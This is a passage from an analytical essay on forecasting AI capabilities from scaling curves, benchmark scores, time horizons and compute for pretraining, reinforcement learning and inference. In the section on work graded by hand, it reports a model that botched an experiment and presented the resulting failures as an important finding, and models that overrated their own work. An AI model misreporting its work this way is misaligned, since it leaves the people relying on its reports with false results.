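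Smooth scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring rules. A buyer may also care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A forecaster can fit the smooth measure and then convert it into the result the buyer needs. In the arithmetic example, that means predicting the success rate per token and raising it to the tenth power.

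Multiple-choice scores are harder to make predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. The probability a model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it might write, tracks compute well. But the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the wrong options, and this comparison weakens the relation with compute. Suppose that scaling raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 10 percent and that of the most tempting wrong one from 1 to 12 percent. The model has learned more about which replies are plausible, but its answer has changed from correct to incorrect. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

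*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) examined existing results on 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in 18, or 39 percent. On the others, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the pattern. The models were small by current standards, and small models more often score near chance, so the failure rate may be lower for frontier models. The result still agrees with the large errors Owen found on single tasks, and it is a good reason to distrust a published curve for one benchmark. A researcher who tries several benchmarks and shows only the one with the cleanest line can make scaling look much more dependable than it is.

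### One scale for many benchmarks

An average over a fixed set of tests stops being informative once models approach the ceiling. Adding harder tests breaks the series, since few old models have taken them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is another sigmoid:

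expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The method assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The method estimates all these values together from benchmark scores alone, provided that some models have been tested on both the easier and the harder benchmarks. This lets Epoch AI compare current models with ones trained on 100,000 times less compute, which would be impossible with any single benchmark.

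The slope of a single benchmark can be misleading, as an example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The same progress therefore looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

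The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The scale has no maximum and no point that marks human ability. The formula defines what counts as an equal step, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Developers who tune their models to popular benchmarks can also inflate those models' index scores. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify, which gets harder as models master the available tests.

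Compute plays no part in the index. A forecaster who wants a price has to fit a second line:

ECI = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The slope b depends on how well developers use their compute, which can change. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the models at the top of the index in November 2026. The same month, METR reported that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, each order of magnitude of compute now goes with a larger gain than it used to, and a slope fitted to models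 from before October 2025 would overstate the compute needed to reach a given target.

### Rating models by the length of the task

METR's own measure has more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 percent *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits

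P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time and h the horizon. At t = h the probability is one half. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If b is 1, the horizon at 80 percent reliability is a quarter of the one at 50 percent, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be 80 percent reliable only on tasks of up to two hours.

The second step fits the horizons of the best models against their release dates:

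h = h₀ × 2^(months/T)

Here T is the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential curve instead of one that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling of an S-curve almost anywhere when the curve is fitted only to its early part.

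Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks for the most recent measurement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the resulting horizon as about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, up from a little over threefold at the older rate. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the new rate and 40 at the old one.

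Human times are the weak point in the data. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added Claude Mythos Preview that month, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The November set contains longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too.

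The growth rate is less fragile than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope by making the human times for those tasks too short compared with those for the easy tasks.

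Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth METR recorded as models passed through that range was probably an artifact of measuring difficulty by task length. Current models are far beyond that range, so it can't explain why growth has since become faster.

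A forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, is a rare test of the trend against later measurements. In January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 because growth seemed to have quickened, and gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed about 40. Some weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low. November's figure of about a working week, though from a different set of tasks, is close to the top of her range and about twice what she would have got by extending the long-run trend for a single year.

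A buyer of compute also has to convert dates into FLOP, and there is barely enough public data to do this. Epoch AI found that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used 64 times as much compute, so the horizon grew about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a horizon of a working week would grow to a working year with 100 times more compute. But this estimate rests on only two models and includes the effect of every improvement in method between them. The horizon grew another 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute for GPT-5. Extrapolating the trend against date means assuming that compute and methods will both keep improving at their recent pace, which depends partly on money.

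Some forecasters combine the two newer measures, using the relation between them to infer time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons inferred this way, at 80 percent reliability, were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported from work inside their companies. Most of that gap probably reflects the difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work, but each conversion also adds error.

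### Checking a fit before relying on it

Few long-range forecasts can be checked yet. A review from the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also calls for independent researchers to compare influential models with outcomes, which forecasters can partly do with existing data.

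- Aggregate over many tasks, and fix the weights before looking at the trend, because the choice of weights can change the forecast. If the investment depends on one ability, such as writing software, fit that ability as well and expect an error closer to 18 points than to 6.
- Hold out the largest models. Removing models at random tests whether the curve can fill gaps between known points, which is much easier than predicting beyond them. Where possible, hold out the newest models too, since a change in training methods can bend the curve.
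- Report the error at each distance, for instance at half an order of magnitude, one and two. Then divide it by the slope to see what it does to the price. Near the ceiling, where the curve is flat, an error of two or three points can cost more than an error of ten on the steep part.
- Don't extend a fit much further than someone has tested it. Owen's figures of 6 and 18 points apply to one order of magnitude. OpenAI managed three, for selected problems and with its own models. A plan that needs five has no such record behind it, however closely the curve follows the existing points. The forecaster can still price the next order of magnitude with a known error, and fit the curve again once that model exists.

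## Choosing an endpoint: what a score says about superhuman performance

To estimate a cost from a fitted curve, a forecaster must first choose a target score, and on a logarithmic curve that choice can affect the estimate more than the fit does. Suppose that a $1 billion training run produces a model that scores 60 on a scale with no maximum, and that each tenfold increase in cost adds 10 points. Suppose also that an average person would score 55, the best experts 75, and a model better than every expert at all paid work 90. The developer has already passed the average person, but matching the best experts would cost about $32 billion, and surpassing every expert at all paid work would cost $1 trillion.

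The example assumes that somebody has marked these human levels on the scale, but a benchmark's makers usually mark at most one, for one group of people doing one kind of task. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the cost of reaching "superhuman performance" without first specifying which people the model must outperform and on which tasks.

### Three targets

The lowest target is to outperform the median member of the public on a stated set of tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, can show this for one narrow kind of task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Players who gave up don't count, so the baseline is somewhat stricter than a true average.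 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels.

A higher target is for the model to outperform the best experts in a field at their own work. Very hard exams such as FrontierMath give some evidence of this, and unsolved research problems give better evidence.

The highest target is a model that does all economically useful work better than any expert. No existing benchmark could show that a model had reached it. The closest are the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, and a test that Epoch AI built from its own staff's work. Both compare models with competent professionals, who may be well short of the best in their fields, and both cover a small range of jobs.

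The word "all" is expensive. If task *i* needs xᵢ further orders of magnitude of compute, a model that is good enough at every task needs

x = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose four tasks need 0, 1, 1.5 and 4 orders of magnitude more compute than today. The average is about 1.6, or 42 times today's compute, but a developer needs 4, or 10,000 times, to do all four. An average score hides this gap whenever a model's abilities are uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Epoch AI found that the best overall score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the subject scores move at a similar pace, Astra's software engineering is about five months behind its mathematics.

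Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fall between the second and third targets. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In November 2026, he judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Someone who reads "almost AGI" as "almost able to replace the workforce" is therefore substituting a much more distant endpoint for his.

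### Mathematics, where models have passed the experts

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers, and Epoch AI keeps most of them private. The top tier, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. Models may search the web and run code. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

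| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | 1 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | 97.6% |

Some of the rise from 38 to 87.8 percent comes from the change of version. Epoch AI released the second version in June 2026, after an audit. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. If the errors had made the official answer wrong in all 42 percent of those problems, a perfect model would have scored only 58 percent on the old version. The highest possible score was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. But anyone who fitted a curve to the old scores and extended it to 95 percent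 might have been estimating the cost of a score that no model could reach.

The new version has a different ceiling problem. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. The main scores use only the private problems, so 97.6 percent means 40 out of 41. A far better mathematician than GPT-6 Astra could solve only one more. The score therefore sets a minimum for the model's ability, and a curve fitted to such scores flattens because the test has almost no unsolved problems left.

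A score can also mislead if the model has seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI has and 55 percent of the 20 held back. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, and Epoch AI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

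Leaked questions are a more plausible worry on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. Because the model might have seen these old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a second test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 percent, down from 78.5 percent on the first test. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Still, a forecaster with only the first test would have concluded that more spending on training could not improve the model's performance.

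An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, and it needs no human baseline because every expert who tried it has failed. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 quantum computing conjecture by its third day. OpenAI's AI has also proved a major result in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long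 and that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version.

AI has therefore reached the second target in theorem proving, because it has done what the best experts had tried and failed to do. These results don't give a success rate, since developers announce the problems their models solve but seldom list all the ones they tried. A low rate may not matter much in mathematics, because a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from a thousand attempts. A company that receives a thousand marketing plans has no similar tool for finding the one excellent plan among them.

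### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure whether AI agents can do paid work from start to finish. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with a paid professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

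The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, up from 4.17 percent for the previous leader, though the new tests also gave the models better software for using tools. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By then Astra had nearly perfect scores on several well-known benchmarks, but it failed about four in five of these projects.

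Dividing the freelancers' median payment by their median time gives about $17 an hour, less than a leading architect or animator charges. A perfect score would show that a model matches competent freelancers, but not how it compares with the best experts.

A model also doesn't need a perfect score to match a freelancer. Suppose a second, equally skilled professional did every project and evaluators compared the two sets of work. Each person would win about half of the projects that weren't ties, so each would do at least as well as the other on about half of all projects or more. An automation rate a little above 50 percent could therefore mean that a model is as good as the freelancers it is compared with. A customer who wants to stop checking the work needs a much higher rate.

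Drawing a sigmoid through the scores of October 2025 and November 2026 shows how much this choice matters.

| Target automation rate | Months after November 2026, at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 6.8 |
| 95% | 12.9 |
| 99% | 19.4 |

These figures are too weak to use as a forecast because they rest on only two points, and the software around the models differed between them. The proportions are more useful. If the score follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, going from 41.3 to 95 percent takes about nine times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 41.3 to 50. If reaching 50 percent multiplied the compute by 2, reaching 95 percent would multiply it by more than 600. A planner could describe either endpoint as "human-level freelance work."

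Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* rates the benchmark "Not enough info", so an investor should ask about the grading before pricing either one.

### Work that people have to grade by hand

Epoch AI has run the hardest of these tests. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to automate three of his own tasks, and the models failed them all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version that followed, with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks come from Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff grade each result by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent means they would be content to hand the task over to the model.

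In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The three researchers would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. An employee could fix the mistake in minutes after noticing it, but would publish something false if they trusted the report.

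Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong found that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster who used the index as a proxy for this kind of work would have missed a large difference. The models also rated their own work above better work by people, which makes it harder to use them to grade their own work.

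No model passed any task, but that result is less conclusive than it sounds. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If the organizers drop each task that models master, the number passed will stay near zero however fast the models improve. The average share of requirements met is a better measure of progress, and any count of passes should include the retired tasks.

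The strict pass rule also holds scores down, as all-or-nothing marking did for GPT-3's arithmetic. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 90 percent of the time, independently, meets all 20 only 12 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would require meeting each one 99.7 percent of the time. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects built from emails, meeting transcripts and data files, shows a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

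Most benchmark makers choose tasks that a program can mark, because hand grading is slow and expensive. This favors AI because developers can use automatic marking to train models on similar tasks, and because automatic marking doesn't cover much of what an employer cares about. When METR (2025) reviewed code that AI agents had written, the reviewers asked whether a project could accept it without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, which are mainly what automatic tests check for, but also for inadequate tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other quality faults.

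### Inflated scores and moving targets

The argument that benchmarks overstate general ability is strong when it is about the level of ability. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath while failing most freelance projects and every task at Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes from early evidence that it can't, although models already help AI researchers a great deal.

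Scores can also be too low. Errors in the first version of FrontierMath lowered scores, and AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that could do a task but gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out bots. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

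The gap between exams and work has also been closing quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent on the revised Tier 4 but could automate only 15.8 percent of the freelance projects. About four months later, its successor automated 41.3 percent. So far the gap looks more like a delay, which an investor can account for, than a fixed limit. Nobody has shown that the delay will be as short for work that takes months or depends on other people.

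Sceptics have often treated a temporary result as a lasting one. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* noted that the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5 percent and had barely moved since the index began. The rate more than tripled within weeks. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish every game. It now reports that people have lost this advantage, and it is planning harder tests.

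A benchmark's maker can plan a harder test without moving the target. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It maintained that position after Astra's result, which it also called a major milestone. Complaints about moving targets are fair when someone says a test will settle the matter and then dismisses it once a model passes. Developers can move a target the other way by headlining the score from their most flattering setup. OpenAI's announcement of Astra leads with 99.9 percent and mentions the special software in a footnote.

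Someone deciding whether to pay for a training run loses more by trusting an inflated score than by demanding too much, because they will have spent the money before they learn that the model is good only at the test. A sceptic who keeps raising the standard also loses, because no result could persuade them to invest. Both can protect themselves by choosing the endpoint before they see the curve.

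### Setting the endpoint before fitting the curve

1. List the work that has to pay for the run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, potentially justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy. A plan on that scale needs a list of those tasks, and a mathematics score can't replace it. For AI research, Epoch AI has drawn up a list of over sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each. The forecaster should mark the tasks that must succeed for the investment to work, because the slowest of them sets the price.

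2. Name the people the model has to match, then measure them. They should have the same tools, time and graders as the model. It is worth paying a second professional to do some of the tasks, since the second person's score shows what "as good as a human" comes to on that test.

3. Derive the pass mark from the cost of a mistake. A draft that an editor will check can be wrong fairly often, while a payment to a supplier can't. Epoch AI argues that demanding high reliability can shorten a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold. In the simplest version of METR's formula, with b equal to 1, the horizon at 99 percent reliability is 1/99 of the horizon at 50 percent. If horizons grow sevenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, making up that difference takes about 2.4 orders of magnitude, or some 230 times the compute.

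4. Check that the test could register success. Someone has to look for wrong answers, keep some questions away from developers, add new ones after each model's training ends, and include tasks that only people can grade. There must also be tasks harder than the target, or the curve will flatten just where the forecaster needs it. Mastered tasks should stay in the total. As a cheap first check, a buyer can copy the Epoch AI researcher who spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his job, trying to get an AI to do them.

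5. Fix the scoring rule, the software around the model and the budget per task. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from UC Berkeley. In September OpenAI listed 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and 53.6 percent even for the model before it. Unless both figures count success in the same way, they can't go on one curve.

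6. Write the endpoint down with a date, and price it alongside a stricter and a looser one. For the Remote Labor Index these might be 50, 80 and 95 percent. If the investment makes sense at 50 percent and would be ruinous at 95, the buyer needs to find out which level customers will accept before spending more on the fit.

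## Deciding what counts as scale: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and algorithms

Once a forecaster has fixed an endpoint, they can use the fitted curve to estimate how many more orders of magnitude of scale the plan needs. In 2020, scale clearly meant pretraining, because developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs. A developer in 2026 can also raise a score with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The developer can also use more *inference*, the computation a model does when it answers, or find a better method that gets more out of the same chips.

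Developers began to scale up reinforcement learning as well as pretraining in 2024, according to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Scores rise at a different rate with each input, and different people pay for them. The developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, however many people use it, while inference costs money for every answer. Anyone who plots recent scores against pretraining compute alone credits pretraining with gains that came from reinforcement learning, inference and algorithms.

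### Pretraining and the turn of 2025

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how that pattern broke. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a large pretraining run, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. For GPT-5, released that summer, another hundredfold step would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

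These releases are weaker evidence than they seemed for the headlines that had already declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5 was a smaller step up in compute than its predecessors. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, guesses that it took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. For that increase, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a fall in loss of about 0.03, from 1.90 to 1.87. OpenAI could have got exactly the loss it expected and still found that customers barely noticed. The comparison with Claude 3.6 Sonnet also can't isolate the effect of the extra pretraining, because it compares two companies' entire methods.

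OpenAI was also short of chips, with about 500,000 at the start of 2025 by You's estimate. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more, so it would likely have occupied around half the fleet for three months. The company also needed those chips for users and experiments. Repeating the hundredfold step every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years might be feasible, at roughly fivefold annual growth. Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the money.

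A large compute budget didn't guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer reported that it didn't do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers blamed weaker algorithms. The pause in pretraining may have ended since then, if delayed larger runs explain the March 2026 jump in OpenAI's loss data.

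### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Reinforcement learning started small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 chip-hours of it, only 3.75 percent of the compute for its pretraining. That figure comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who wanted to know whether results at this stage are as predictable as loss is in pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed a sigmoid:

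R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the curve's steepness. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

B was about 2 for the recommended recipe in one set of comparisons. At that value, the model reaches 90 percent of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times. Further compute then adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the model, the tasks or the method.

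Such changes move the ceiling. A larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final level. In one early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the last layer lifted the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, which no amount of extra compute could have done under the old setting. (The fix mattered much less for the small model once the other improvements were in.)

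The test covered only a small range, though, for someone planning to use a thousand times more compute. Predicting the second half of a run means extrapolating by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results from models with a thousandth of the compute. The held-back problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both matched the data almost perfectly. Its extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Forecasters therefore still have to choose between a straight line and a sigmoid, with even less data than usual.

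Reinforcement learning may make a model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem on 2 percent of attempts. Given 100 attempts, it will succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 50 percent per attempt, users get a far better product, but the model may only be solving problems it could already solve with enough attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a study that found this pattern. The trained models did better when they had a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. If that holds generally, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

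Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disagrees in part, citing tasks, including many of METR's, that models could not do before reinforcement learning no matter how long they ran. In 2026 models have also gone on to complete week-long software tasks and prove new theorems, which is further evidence against a low limit. But developers were also improving pretraining, and outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from each.

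### A millionfold increase for one generation

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord estimated how much compute these gains require. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, over what seems to be a hundredfold increase in compute. More inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, going from 20 to 80 percent that way would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this, with the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude.

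Ord then compared inference and reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which is the increase between one GPT generation and the next. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more compute.

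| Input | Increase worth one GPT generation | How the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times | once per model |
| Inference | 1,000 times | with every use |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | once per model |

Developers had still paid little for their gains, because they began with so little reinforcement learning. The figures below are based on Ord's reasoning and assume a model whose pretraining costs one unit.

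| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row represents a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which yields a similar improvement each time. The first increase adds 9 percent to the training cost, and the last multiplies it by more than nine. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached the level in the third row. Ord concluded that developers might get one more cheap jump, but that another millionfold increase was infeasible.

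Epoch AI considers the evidence for these numbers thin. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis, the charts have few points, and the company had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning when it cost so little. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method on similar tests, although at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's millionfold increase to a thousandfold, so his estimate is too sensitive to the recipe to base a budget on. His point about the small starting base is more reliable because it needs only arithmetic, and it means that forecasters shouldn't assume the gains of 2024 and 2025 will continue at the same low cost.

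### Inference moves the bill to the user

A model can use more inference by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts. Over the useful range, scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in tokens raises scores from 20 to 80 percent on several tests, though on others the score levels off sooner.

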